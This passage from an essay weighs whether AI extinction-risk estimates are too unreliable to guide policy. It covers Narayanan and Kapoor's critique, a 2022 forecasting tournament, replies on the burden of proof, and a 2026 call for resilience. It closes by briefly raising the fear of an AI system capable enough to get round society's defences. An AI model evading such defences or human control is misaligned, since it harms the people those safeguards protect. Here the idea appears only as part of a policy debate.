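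**Competing companies make the decisions.** Brookhaven could have delayed its collider for a few years and lost little but time. A company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival. Asilomar had a milder version of this problem, because Stanford was seeking a patent, but the field was small enough for everyone to pause together. The precedents are therefore too lenient a standard for AI, because they relied on the people in charge to stop if the findings were bad, and those people had less to lose by stopping. One advantage of competition over wartime secrecy is that researchers can resign and publish their objections, as Coxon did.

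### Whether missing numbers excuse or condemn

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments should ignore the published estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a tested theory, and they think that AI extinction has neither. They reject animal extinctions as a reference class because these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. In their view, the estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

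Their main evidence is a forecasting tournament held in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the specialists gave figures close to zero.

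A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to believe their estimate of a very small risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1 per cent. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

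They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such figures. They argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, and they think restrictions would probably increase the danger.

Aryeh Englander replied, in a comment on their blog, AI Snake Oil, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

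Missing numbers can also be a reason for more caution. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what difference it makes whether officials believe the risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Under the limit attributed to Compton, it makes no difference, because both figures are far above the limit. Someone who accepts that limit doesn't need a precise estimate, only a good reason to think the risk is far below 0.01 per cent. Häggström holds that developers must supply that reason.

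Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions take away freedom. But if the danger is real, developers also impose it on others, so it is hard to see why only those who want restrictions should have to justify themselves. Ignorance alone can't justify a ban, but there is more reason for caution about AI than about Carroll's alien spaceships, because researchers have described how AI might go wrong and some of the people building it take the danger seriously.

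By November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were placing more emphasis on preparing for powerful AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology whose abilities will keep improving quickly. They expect people and organisations to adapt more slowly than the technology improves, and they expect this slower adaptation to set the pace of change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, although in the three researchers' own trials expert reviewers had rejected the papers that leading systems wrote. They accept that slowing change can give society valuable time, but criticise opponents of the industry for relying mainly on slower progress to keep people safe. They want society to build resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's dangers.

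Resilience meets much of Englander's demand, because better defences against hacking or epidemics would be useful whether the risk from AI is large or small. It would help least against the danger Hubinger and Häggström fear most, an AI system capable enough to get round those defences.
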